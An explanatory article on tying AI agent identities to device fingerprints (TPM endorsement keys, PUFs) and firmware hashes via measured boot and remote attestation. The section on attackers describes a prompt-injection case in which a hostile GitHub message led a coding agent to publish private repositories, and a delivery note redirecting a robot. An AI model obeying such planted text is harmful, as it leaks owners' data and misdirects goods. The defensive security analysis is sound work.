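# Binding AI Agent Identifiers to Device Fingerprints and Firmware Hashes

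## What it means to tie an agent to a machine and its firmware

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software or a machine body, such as a coding assistant that publishes packages or a robot that fetches goods. Services recognise it by its agent identifier, a lasting name. Binding that identifier to a device fingerprint and a firmware hash ties the name to one physical machine and to the low-level software the machine started with. The device fingerprint is a value that singles out the machine, usually computed from a key inside one of its chips. The firmware hash is a short value computed from the start-up code, and it changes if the code changes. A service that checks both can refuse a request that uses the right name but comes from the wrong computer, or from the right computer after somebody has altered its firmware. The hardware for these checks is older than today's agents,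 but most proposals to use it for agents date from 2026 and are preprints or individual drafts.

### Secrets that work from anywhere

Agents commonly identify themselves with something much simpler, a secret string that they send with each request. One widespread kind is the bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012) define in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* as a token that anyone who possesses it can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. An API key, the string a program sends to a service to use it, works in much the same way. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and that only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Ganesan (2026) writes in *Agent Authenticator* that such secrets work "from any machine, for anything they permit".

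Ganesan cites two figures for the scale of the problem. The first is 2,349 credentials taken from 1,079 developer machines in August 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The malware searched developers' computers for secrets and posted them in public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked secrets, reported the count in *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) and found that about half of the secrets still worked when it tested them. The number of machines is less certain. GitGuardian's summary gives 1,079 "compromised developer systems", but its analysis gets that figure by counting the repositories that held at least one secret. A day later the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, and those contained another 82,901 secrets. GitGuardian thinks they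 very likely did this through GitHub's ordinary programming interface alone, without returning to the victims' machines.

The second figure, 28.65 million, is the number of secrets newly added to public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). It includes leaks by people as well as by agents, and a leaked secret has not necessarily been stolen. About 1.28 million of these secrets belonged to AI services, up 81%. Owners are slow to cancel leaked secrets. Of those that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

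Thieves now specifically target agents' credentials. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports the security company Symantec's finding that new versions of the Aoki malware steal keys and tokens for Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, among others. A thief can then act as the developer and get past safeguards that assume a trusted user sent the request. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026), published the same month, describes how a single leaked key that nobody had revoked led to the theft of GitHub tokens and then to a malicious software release.

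### Keys, signatures and nonces

A warehouse robot called R7 is run by a computer, its controller, which contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM is a security component that holds keys and records which firmware and software the controller started. R7's agent plans the robot's trips and asks the warehouse's stock system for permission before the robot takes goods from a shelf. If the agent sent a bearer token with its request, anyone who copied the token could order goods off the shelves from another computer.

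A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same value, changing one character gives a very different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. The stock system can therefore check whether a large program matches its approved version by comparing their hashes.

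A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. R7's agent uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. The stock system then uses the public key to check that the signature was made with that private key and that the message hasn't changed since. Because the agent never sends the private key, someone who reads the traffic cannot use what they see to sign a different message.

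In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) use the SHA-256 hash of an agent's public key as its identifier. To take R7's identifier, an attacker would need a second key pair whose public key has the same hash, and finding one would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Their simulation keeps only 64 bits of the hash, which reduces this to about 2⁶⁴ attempts, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹. They note that a real deployment would use the full hash.

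A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a particular name. It lets the stock system accept an agent it has not encountered before, provided the system trusts the authority. The certificates in Nguyen and Husain's design list the agent identifier, its organisation and role, the issuer and the period of validity. Chip manufacturers also issue certificates for the long-lived endorsement keys in their TPMs.

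Signatures alone don't prevent replay, in which an eavesdropper records a signed request and sends it again later. To prevent this, the stock system first sends a nonce, a random number used once, and R7 signs the nonce together with its request. A replayed request contains an old nonce, so the stock system rejects it.

All of this can run without special hardware, but then the agent isn't tied to anything physical. If R7's private key is stored in a file, a thief can copy the file and sign as R7 from anywhere, so the key has to be kept somewhere that makes copying hard.

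### Firmware, TPMs and roots of trust

That place is R7's TPM, which signs inside the chip and does not release the private key. The hash of the matching public key can serve as the device fingerprint.

NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. In R7, firmware starts the controller and runs parts such as the network card. It runs before the operating system and at a lower level, so altered firmware can give false information to everything that loads after it, including security software.

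Each component hashes the next one before handing over control, to record what started. The recorded hash is called a measurement. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a device whose read-only start-up code measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. In a machine like R7, the measurements go into the TPM's Platform Configuration Registers, which accumulate them until the next restart.

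A checker has to trust the first hardware or code in the chain of measurements, called the root of trust, because no earlier component can measure it. In practice the manufacturer vouches for the root of trust, so a firmware hash can be no more reliable than the manufacturer's work on that component.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor-protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Ganesan ranks it above a TPM, which protects the key but leaves the software on the host exposed. Stronger TEEs also isolate the agent's code and measure the software that runs it. R7 has only a TPM, so its key is better protected than its agent.

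### Attester, verifier and relying party

Remote attestation means proving a machine's identity and state to a party elsewhere. The usual terms for it come from RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture (Birkholz et al.). The attester, here R7, is the machine that produces signed claims about itself, called evidence. The verifier judges that evidence. The relying party, here the stock system, uses the verifier's judgement to decide whether R7 may take the goods.

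The verifier needs reference values and endorsements from outside sources. Reference values are the measurements it should expect from approved firmware, and they often come from the firmware's maker. Endorsements are statements, typically from the hardware's manufacturer, that the device can measure and sign reliably. Without endorsements, a verifier could not tell whether a signature was made inside a genuine chip or by a program imitating one.

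The evidence can take one of two routes. In the passport model, R7 sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to the stock system. R7 can show the same result to several services, but the result ages between issue and use. In the background-check model, R7 gives its evidence to the stock system, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer.

A fresh nonce shows only that R7 signed after the stock system chose the number. The measurements inside the signed statement may be much older. If R7 last restarted three weeks ago, its firmware measurements are three weeks old, even if the signature is new. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence.

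### Three claims in one proof

A full binding combines three claims about a request: it comes from the agent with this name, it was sent from this device, and the device started with this firmware. Each claim can be true while the others are false, as a few cases from the warehouse show.

| What happens | Agent name | Device | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's key from a file and uses it on a laptop | holds | fails | fails |
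| Someone copies R7's whole disk, agent key included, to R8, a robot of the same model with approved firmware | holds | fails | holds |
| Someone installs altered firmware on R7 | holds | holds | fails |
| R8's own agent makes a request from R8 | fails | fails | holds |
| A technician runs a different agent on R7 | fails | holds | holds |
| A technician runs a different agent on R7 and alters its firmware | fails | holds | fails |

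The name "holds" in the first two rows only in the sense that the signature matches the key on record, which is all a check of the name can establish. Nguyen and Husain secretly replaced an agent's model in a simulated federation of eight organisations. The agent's key and certificate stayed the same, so the identity checks passed, and the attack succeeded every time until the researchers added a check of the model itself. Sokolov (2026) similarly notes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the signature on a record shows which key the software held, but not what the software was.

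Sokolov also ran a small test with a TPM emulated in software and a made-up value in place of the AI model. When one measurement changed, the chip's signature remained valid but the measurements no longer matched the reference values. When Sokolov replayed an old statement, its signature and measurements passed the checks but the nonce was wrong. The verifier gave a different verdict in each case. Because the setup was simulated, the test demonstrates the logic of the checks but does not show how well real hardware resists attack.

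The difference between the device claim and the firmware claim matters in ordinary administration too. Birkholz and colleagues describe a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. A laptop can be healthy, with every measurement as expected, and still belong to someone else, so the company needs a value specific to the device, such as its public key, as well as proof of health.

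If the stock system checked each claim separately, an attacker could get a signature from the agent's key in one place, a valid fingerprint from an enrolled robot in another and a good firmware report from an approved machine in a third. Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be securely tied to the environment it describes, so that nobody can pass off a healthy machine's evidence as another's. For R7, this means that a single proof, made for one request, has to cover the agent's name, the TPM's key and the firmware measurements.

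### Who might attack R7

A credential thief copies secrets and uses them elsewhere, as in the Nx case. Malware running alongside the agent can do this, and Ganesan's list of adversaries includes malware with the same privileges as the agent's user. A key that cannot leave the TPM prevents this copying, but it does not by itself stop malware on R7 from using the chip to produce signatures.

Suppose someone wants to clone R7. Anyone with the files can run many copies of its agent, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that without binding to hardware, nobody can enforce a limit of one instance per agent. R8 can run a perfect copy of R7's agent, but it has a different chip and therefore a different fingerprint.

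An attacker who replaces the firmware leaves the agent's name and the device alone but changes the code the device runs at startup. The replacement may be malicious, or it may be an older version from the real manufacturer with a known flaw.

A dishonest operator has physical access to the robot. For example, a contractor who runs R7 for the warehouse might want it to report approved firmware while it runs something else. The contractor can open the case, attach instruments to the chip and take as long as they like. Researchers disagree about whether to count this attacker. Ganesan excludes physical attacks on secure hardware, and anyone with administrator rights on a developer's machine. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the device's own user or owner must not be able to extract its keys. For a robot that works on other people's premises, it seems right to count the operator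 as a possible attacker, because the person with most to gain from a false report may be the one who looks after the machine.

The last attacker feeds the agent hostile text, which the agent reads while working and mistakes for instructions. The attacker never touches R7's keys or firmware. In a 2025 case that Ganesan cites, a malicious message in a public GitHub project led a coding agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. In the warehouse, the text might be an instruction on a delivery note that R7 scans, directing it to bring a pallet to the wrong door. R7's agent would then ask for permission under its own name, from its own machine, with approved firmware, and its proof would pass the stock system's checks.

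## How a device fingerprint identifies one physical machine

The stock system needs a value that identifies R7 and no other robot, not even R8, which is the same model. This fingerprint must stay the same over time and be hard for another machine to present. The available methods differ most in how well they prevent impersonation. Software can read a machine's serial numbers or time its processor, but anyone who controls the software can change what it reports. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret inside the chip. A fingerprint made from a TPM's endorsement key is also backed by the manufacturer's certificate.

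### Serial numbers and network addresses

The simplest fingerprint is a hash of identifiers the machine already has. Anti-cheat programs for video games build hardware IDs this way. One of them, Vanguard, reportedly uses the addresses of the computer's network cards and details of its platform (*If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, 2024). On R7, a program could read the serial numbers of the disk and mainboard, join them to the network card's address and hash the result. R7 and R8 would get different hashes if any of these values differed, and R7's hash would stay the same until a technician replaced one of the parts.

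The stock system never examines the parts themselves. It receives a message from a program on R7, which gets the values from the operating system. Whoever controls the operating system can change those values, and a thief who has copied them can send them from a laptop. Hashing doesn't prevent this, because false values can be hashed as easily as true ones. A nonce doesn't prevent it either, because the thief can attach a new nonce to the old serial numbers without needing a secret that only R7 holds.

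Descriptions based on settings are weaker still. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna et al., 2022) tested the commercial fingerprinting service FingerprintJS Pro on groups of identical office computers. The service gave the same fingerprint to nine of ten computers of one model and to all 23 of another. These descriptions can also change for trivial reasons. *CPU-Auth* (Swift, 2026) found that installing a font changed the FingerprintJS fingerprint.

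### Measuring clocks, processors and memory

Physical measurements can distinguish machines that have the same parts and settings. An early example is clock drift, because each machine's clock runs slightly fast or slow. *Robust Wireless Fingerprinting via Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (2019) recounts that researchers estimated this drift from timestamps in ordinary network traffic and found it fairly steady on each device and different across devices. But *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* (2020) describes later work in which the drift was not completely stable and most devices' values were close to zero, making those devices hard to tell apart.

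Drift is also easy to imitate. *Cloaking the Clock* (2017), a study of networks inside vehicles, points out that the receiver estimates drift from when messages arrive, and the sender controls when they leave. Suppose R7's clock runs slow by 50 parts per million, so messages scheduled once a second leave every 1.00005 seconds. An impostor whose clock runs fast by 20 parts per million can match R7 by waiting an extra 70 microseconds before each message.

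Graphics processors (GPUs) have a richer pattern because they contain many small processing units that run at slightly different speeds. Laor and colleagues wrote a web page that draws a set of points, slows down the drawing of selected points, and records how long each drawing takes. They tested it on 88 devices in nine groups of matching hardware. Among ten computers with the same Nvidia card, their classifier identified the right machine 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Among 23 older Intel computers, its accuracy ranged from 15.2% to 63.7%, depending on how the page measured time. When the researchers swapped the processors of two computers, the fingerprints moved with the processors, so the method was measuring the chip rather than data left on the disk.

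Accuracy fell sharply outside the laboratory. The same team gathered measurements from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In a test on part of this data, the classifier identified the right device 5.4% of the time when it had one earlier set of measurements from each device, and 9.2% when it had ten. Random guessing would be right 0.05% of the time, so the measurement would help an advertiser who combines it with other clues, but it is too inaccurate to be the only check on a robot's identity.

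Swift tackled an easier problem, deciding whether two measurements came from the same device, by timing the main processor while a web page made it speed up and slow down. The best neural network was right 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but the published scores may describe only the last batch of the validation set. Swift lists 9,448 pairs of measurements in that set, yet the accuracy, precision and recall of all three neural networks fit a test of exactly 40 pairs. Dividing 9,448 pairs into Swift's batches of 64 also leaves a last batch of 40. Swift left the harder case of telling apart two devices of the same model to future work.

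Newer measurements seem to distinguish devices better, though they cover few devices. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two GPUs of the same model. Their average memory delays were nearly identical (277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles), but the pattern of delays across their processing units differed clearly (correlation of only 0.63). In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and recorded the order in which they reached it. Among 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, they identified the right one 98.8% of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs.

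Memory chips vary as well. Repeatedly reading the same rows of memory can flip bits in neighbouring cells, an effect called Rowhammer. *FP-Rowhammer* (Venugopalan, Lowe-Power and colleagues, 2023) used the pattern of flips to tell 98 memory modules apart. The researchers calculated that five flips in one row of 65,536 cells could form about 2⁷³ patterns, more than enough to label every row of memory in the world. Real cells don't flip every time, so they repeated the process and compared how often each cell flipped. They reported 99.91% accuracy, with no loss over ten days. The method never matched two different modules, but it failed to recognise about 3% of genuine matches. It identifies the memory module rather than the whole machine, and a technician can move the module from R7 to R8.

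Even a highly accurate fingerprint can be reported falsely. The stock system still receives a list of numbers, and Swift acknowledges that an attacker could intercept such a list and resend it. To prevent this, Tee and Happel have the server choose a new random seed each time, which changes the race and therefore the result. The server must have recorded the GPU's results for those seeds beforehand, and the attacker must be unable to predict or simulate them. Tee and Happel did not test whether an attacker could predict or simulate the results, or whether the fingerprints survive temperature changes or a restart.

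### Physically unclonable functions

PUFs use the same variation. A circuit amplifies random differences, such as small differences in the voltage at which transistors switch, and suppresses environmental noise (*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, 2026). The chip produces the result when it needs it, so no secret has to be stored in permanent memory, where a thief could look for it.

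A common type of physical unclonable function (PUF) uses static random-access memory (SRAM), a fast type of memory found in most processors. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) describes each SRAM cell as a pair of circuits connected in a loop, which settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Manufacturing makes one side a little stronger, so most cells settle the same way each time. The PUF's input, called the challenge, is a memory address, and its output, called the response, is the bits that appear there at power-up. The owner records responses from the device in a secure place. Later, the verifier sends one of the same challenges and compares the new response with the recorded one.

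The two responses rarely match exactly. Engineers measure the difference by the fractional Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. The within-device distance is measured between repeated responses from one chip and should be close to 0%. The between-device distance is measured between responses from different chips to the same challenge and should be close to 50%, the value for unrelated random bits. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) collects both figures from 37 designs that work on existing hardware.

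| What the design measures | Average distance between devices | Distance within one device |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM values at power-up (several designs) | 42.6% to 51.2% | 0% to 9.6% |
| Main memory read too quickly (Miskelly et al.) | 47.95% | 6.41% |
| Processor run too fast (PI PUF) | 50.93% | 1.13% |
| Processor run at too low a voltage (Japa et al.) | 30.66% | 7.99% |
| GPU run too fast (G-PUF) | 55.61% | 9.91% |

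Every row of the table shows a wide gap, but the table doesn't rank the designs because, as Li and Merchant warn, the original studies used different conditions. Suppose R7 gives a 256-bit response with a within-device distance of 5%. About 13 bits will differ from the recorded response, whereas R8's response would differ in about 128. The verifier could accept any response with up to 64 wrong bits. If the bits were independent and evenly split between 0 and 1, another chip would pass by chance less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Real bits are somewhat biased and correlated, which makes a chance match more likely.

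Heat and age add noise. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026), which tested 14 circuit boards between 10 and 50 °C, reports noise well under 10% for most SRAM modules, though it can be higher under some temperature conditions. Designers can avoid the least reliable cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports that, with strict cell selection, at most one bit flipped at temperatures up to 80 °C or after five hours of continuous operation, a period far shorter than a robot's working life.

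A few wrong bits are harmless when the verifier compares responses, but when a response is hashed into a key, even one wrong bit gives a completely different key. A fuzzy extractor therefore stores helper data, which it uses to correct errors in the response before hashing it. The following example uses a five-bit response and a simple code whose only valid words are 00000 and 11111.

1. At enrolment, R7's cells give 10110. The chip picks a code word at random, say 11111, and combines it with the response, writing 1 wherever the two differ. The result, 01001, is the helper data, and R7 can store it openly.
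2. Later the cells give 10010, with one bit wrong. Combining this with the helper data gives 11011.
3. The nearest code word is 11111. Combining that with the helper data restores the original response, 10110.

Anyone who reads the helper data 01001 knows that the response was either 10110 or 01001, so five bits of memory yield only one secret bit. The code also corrects too few errors for real use. If each cell is wrong 5% of the time, three or more of the five cells are wrong in about 0.12% of cases, and a key with 128 such bits would come out wrong about 14% of the time. Practical systems therefore use stronger codes, more reliable cells or both.

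How an attacker copies a PUF depends on how many challenges it accepts. An SRAM PUF has only as many challenges as the memory has addresses, so an attacker who can read the memory at power-up can record every response. Engineers call a PUF with so few challenges a weak PUF. It works well for making a key inside the chip, provided other software cannot read the raw bits.

A strong PUF accepts too many challenges to record. In one well-known type, the arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a series of stages. Each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals swap paths at one stage, and the response is 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ challenges, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The delays simply add up, however, so the response depends on the sign of a weighted sum:

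response = sign(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₆₄x₆₄)

The x values follow from the challenge by a known rule, and the weights w describe the chip. An attacker who estimates these 65 weights can build a program that predicts R7's response to any challenge without R7's chip. Estimating the weights is a standard machine-learning problem, and each challenge-response pair the attacker observes is a training example.

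Designers have tried to block such modelling attacks by combining several arbiter PUFs or feeding one into another. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) reports that neural networks have since modelled several supposedly harder variants with fewer examples than earlier attacks needed. The paper recommends that researchers report the number of examples an attack requires as well as its accuracy, since attacks on two designs may reach the same accuracy with very different numbers of examples.

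Some designs have held up in published tests. In *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026), three types of model based on decision trees fit their training examples perfectly but correctly predicted only 50% to 52% of the bits in new responses, about as well as guessing. This is weak evidence of safety, because a decision tree can memorise examples without finding a formula like the one above, and a different kind of model might find it.

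It is safer to keep a PUF's responses inside the chip and derive a private key from them. R7 then sends only signatures, so an eavesdropper gets no responses to learn from. Companies are starting to aim such products at AI agents. The Dutch startup Fortaegis, which gives each chip an identity based on its physical variations, plans commercial production in 2027, according to Move the Needle's *AI agents need identities. Can those identities be anchored in silicon?* (2026).

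### Endorsement keys and what the manufacturer signs

A remote service receives only a chip's public key, whether the chip stores its private key or derives it from a PUF. The service therefore still needs the manufacturer's endorsement of the chip. For a TPM, that endorsement is its endorsement key certificate.

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a worldwide registry of agents and bases its strongest identities on the endorsement key. The formula is short:

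fingerprint = SHA-256(encoded public endorsement key)

The encoding, a standard called DER, turns the key and the name of its algorithm into a fixed sequence of bytes, so everyone who hashes the same key gets the same result. The hash is 64 hexadecimal characters long. Drake hashes the key instead of its certificate so that the fingerprint stays the same if the manufacturer issues a new certificate for an old key.

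The TPM derives the endorsement key from a fixed template and a secret seed inside the chip. These inputs always produce the same key, so R7's fingerprint survives a restart or a new operating system. Accidental duplicates are not a practical concern. If ten billion TPMs had independently chosen keys, the probability that any two fingerprints matched would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁸.

However, a key made on a laptop would have an equally unusual hash. Only the manufacturer's signature ties R7's key to a physical chip. The manufacturer's root key normally signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the endorsement key's certificate. In Drake's system a registrar, the organisation that enrols agents, checks every signature in this chain up to a root on an approved list. It also reads the chip's maker and model from the certificate and ignores what the agent claims about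 them.

The certificate and fingerprint are easy to copy, but they aren't enough to impersonate R7, because the enrolment exchange also requires the private key inside R7's TPM. An impostor would have to extract that key or obtain a false certificate from the manufacturer. If a manufacturer's certificates become untrustworthy, Drake's registry keeps the affected identities but stops treating them as hardware-backed until they qualify again.

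A signature can make even a serial number trustworthy. For security tokens, which are small devices that hold keys, Drake hashes a text such as "piv:yubico:26877085", made from a manufacturer code and the token's serial number. The registrar may take the number only from a signed statement backed by the manufacturer's certificates. Software could report any serial number, but the signed statement proves that the key was made on the token with that number.

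### Physical and virtual TPMs

TPMs come in several forms. A discrete TPM, such as Infineon's, is a separate chip on the mainboard. A firmware TPM, such as Intel's PTT or AMD's fTPM, runs in a protected part of the main processor. A virtual TPM is a program provided by a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. Drake sorts these and other ways of holding a key into five trust tiers.

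| Tier | What holds the key | What the fingerprint identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Discrete or firmware TPM | One physical TPM |
| Portable | Smart card or security token | One physical token |
| Enclave | Secure area of a processor | One key |
| Virtual | Virtual TPM or cloud key service | One key |
| Declared | Ordinary software | One key |

Discrete and firmware TPMs share the top tier because both offer one certified anchor per physical platform, which is a reasonable basis for counting machines. Being in this tier also implies strong protection against key theft, a separate property that depends on the particular chip.

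Virtual TPMs rank lower because the hypervisor's operator, such as a cloud company, can create as many as it likes without buying hardware, and each has its own seed and endorsement key. A virtual TPM can still protect a key from outsiders, which benefits a customer who trusts the operator. To tell virtual TPMs from physical ones, a registrar can check who signed the certificate. An earlier version of the draft, from May 2026, lists VMware and Microsoft as signers for virtual TPMs and Intel, AMD and Infineon for physical ones.

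The enclave tier does not guarantee that a key is inside the secure area, because some platforms cannot prove this to an outside registrar. In those cases, Drake lets the registrar accept the first key it receives on trust. That key could be held in ordinary software, so Drake tells services not to treat the tier alone as proof that nobody can extract the key.

### What 10,000 identities would cost

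Counting machines matters because one operator can run many agents and present them as unrelated, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. The operator could then outvote other participants or get around a request limit. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats Sybil attacks as an open problem for AI agents, since copying an agent costs almost nothing. In the May version of the registry draft, Drake wrote that creating N identities would require N physical devices, which would make large-scale fraud "economically infeasible".

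Hardware sets a minimum cost per identity, but whether that makes fraud infeasible depends on what the identities are worth. If the cheapest accepted device costs p, then 10,000 identities cost 10,000 × p. At illustrative prices of $5 and $50 per device, the totals are $50,000 and $500,000. Either total would deter a spammer who expects to earn $1 from each identity before services block it, but not someone who expects to earn $200 from each.

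An attacker can buy a security token for each further identity instead of another robot or computer, because Drake allows a machine to use a separate token to support a further identity. Many tokens could therefore be connected to one computer. The attacker does have to keep the tokens, because whoever holds a token controls its identity. Someone who already owns 10,000 computers with TPMs pays nothing extra for hardware. The same is true of someone whose malware has taken over 10,000 of other people's computers, if the malware can enrol TPMs that the owners have never registered.

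Many TPMs carry two certified endorsement keys, one for each of two common algorithms, and the May draft accepted either. The keys have different hashes, so one chip could have supported two identities, and 5,000 chips could have supported 10,000 identities. The same chip could also have enrolled again in a separate namespace, a section of the registry with its own identifiers.

The October version closes both gaps. It accepts only one type of endorsement key, which the TPM must derive again from its seed during enrolment, and it has a single namespace for real use. Drake's registrar had tried the new enrolment check only in a proof of concept on four TPMs and had not yet put it into service. The same chip could still support a new identity if the TPM2_ChangeEPS command gave it a new seed and the manufacturer certified the resulting key. Drake now writes that the system relies on identities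 being costly and accountable, "not on a fixed ratio of identities to devices".

A dishonest registrar could avoid buying hardware by inventing 10,000 random fingerprints and reporting that each came from a genuine TPM. The registry would accept them because it checks only that no two fingerprints are the same.

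## How a firmware hash records what a machine started

R7's fingerprint stays the same when somebody replaces its firmware, because the endorsement key depends only on the chip. The stock system therefore needs a second value that depends on the code the controller started. It cannot rely on a program on R7 to report the firmware's hash because, as with serial numbers, altered software could report any value. Measured boot instead records each component's hash before the component runs, in a register that later software cannot restore to an earlier value.

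### Measuring each stage before it runs

For PCs and similar machines, the rules for measured boot are in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023). The group is the industry body that also defines the TPM. If R7's controller follows the specification, it starts like this:

1. The processor and the TPM reset together, which returns the TPM's boot registers to their starting value, normally zero. The processor then runs a small piece of code that only the manufacturer can change. This code is the root of trust.
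2. The root of trust hashes the main firmware, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then starts the firmware.
3. The firmware hashes the bootloader, sends that hash to the TPM and starts the bootloader.
4. The bootloader does the same with the operating system's kernel.

A typical TPM has only 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), so it cannot keep every hash separately. It combines them instead. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a boot register. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement and hashes the two together:

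PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means "joined end to end".

An altered bootloader runs only after its own hash is in the register. It can add more measurements, but it cannot remove that one. The scheme depends on the root of trust starting the TPM properly. If that step fails, later code could start the TPM and record a false history. After such a failure, the specification requires the root of trust to make the TPM inaccessible, or to restart or disable the machine.

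### An example with small numbers

The arithmetic is easy to follow with a toy function in place of SHA-256:

H(x, y) = (31x + y) mod 997

This means multiplying x by 31, adding y, and keeping the remainder after division by 997. Suppose R7's firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 120, 45 and 300.

| Component | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 |
| Firmware, 120 | 31 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 |
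| Bootloader, 45 | 31 × 120 + 45 = 3,765 | 774 |
| Kernel, 300 | 31 × 774 + 300 = 24,294 | 366 |

If someone alters the bootloader so that its measurement is 46, the register goes from 120 to 775 and ends at 397. The final value differs even though the kernel is the same as before. The order of the measurements also affects the final value. With the first two swapped, the register goes from 45 to 518 and ends at 406.

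Unlike SHA-256, the toy function's output is easy to forge. An attacker whose altered bootloader has left the register at 397 can extend it once more with 23. Since 31 × 397 + 23 leaves a remainder of 366, the register then holds the approved value.

### What the registers cover

The specification divides the measurements among several registers so that a verifier can be strict about some parts of the machine and lenient about others. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists how Linux systems use the registers and what makes many of them change.

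| PCR | What it records | What typically changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer's main firmware | A firmware update |
| 1 | Firmware settings and hardware configuration | Replacing the processor or memory |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers from add-in cards, and their settings | Adding, removing or updating a card |
| 4 | The bootloader and attempts to start one | A bootloader update |
| 5 | Bootloader settings and the disk's partition table | Adding or removing a partition |
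| 7 | The secure boot policy | Turning secure boot on or off, or changing its certificates |
| 8 to 15 | The operating system | Depends on the system |

As a rough guide, even-numbered registers from 0 to 7 hold measurements of code and odd-numbered ones hold measurements of configuration, according to ZEDEDA's *TPM PCR Index Security Implications*. Before the first bootloader starts, the firmware extends all eight with a fixed marker, which separates its own measurements from those added by later software. Registers 16 and 23 cannot serve as a record of the boot because any program can reset them.

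A "firmware hash" can therefore mean several things. If the stock system checks only PCR 0, R7 passes even if its bootloader has been altered, because the bootloader's hash goes into PCR 4. The stock system has to specify which registers it requires.

The registers also don't identify the machine. If R7 and R8 start the same code with the same settings, their values should match. The Trusted Computing Group forbids firmware from putting serial numbers into PCRs 1 and 3, so that owners can use one expected value for a whole fleet. Firmware doesn't always seem to follow this rule, since the UAPI Group says PCR 1 typically contains serial and model numbers. An operator should compare PCR 1 across real robots before relying on a shared value.

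### Event logs and reference values

A register value of 397 shows the verifier that something differs from the approved start, but not what. The firmware also keeps an event log. Each entry contains the register number, the type of event, the hash and usually a description, such as the bootloader's location on the disk. The log is too large for the TPM, so it is stored in ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can edit it. The Trusted Computing Group describes the information in it as "valuable but untrusted".

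R7 sends the log together with a quote, the TPM's signed statement of its register values. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, describe three checks that a verifier then makes:

- The quote's signature comes from a genuine TPM.
- Every hash in the log belongs to a known component.
- Repeating the extend operations listed in the log gives the register values in the quote.

In the toy example, the altered bootloader leaves the register at 397. If the log lists the true measurements, 120, 46 and 300, replaying it gives 397, which matches the quote, but 46 is not an approved measurement. If the attacker changes 46 to 45 in the log, every listed measurement is approved, but the replay gives 366, which does not match the quote.

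Replaying the log protects its hashes better than its descriptions. A bootloader's hash covers the program but not the log's note of where it came from, so an attacker could change the note without affecting the replay. Manufacturers can store a hash of the whole log in the TPM to reveal such changes, but a verifier should still identify components by their hashes.

An altered bootloader can also add misleading log entries after its own, making it look as though it failed to start and the machine moved on to another disk. Its own hash is still in the log, so the Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to ignore code from boot attempts that appear to have failed.

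The approved measurements, or reference values, can be stored as final register values or as hashes of individual components. Final values are simpler to compare, but there can be many more of them. If R7's firmware, bootloader and kernel each have four approved versions, a single register has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible final values, but there are only 12 component hashes.

Manufacturers need a common format for publishing these values. According to TianoCore, an open-source project for PC firmware, the Trusted Computing Group's firmware specification covers the evidence from the running machine, and its Reference Integrity Manifests supply the values to compare with that evidence. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a related format. Sokolov names Veraison as a widely used open-source verifier, although Sokolov's test used a simple recorded good state instead of CoRIM files.

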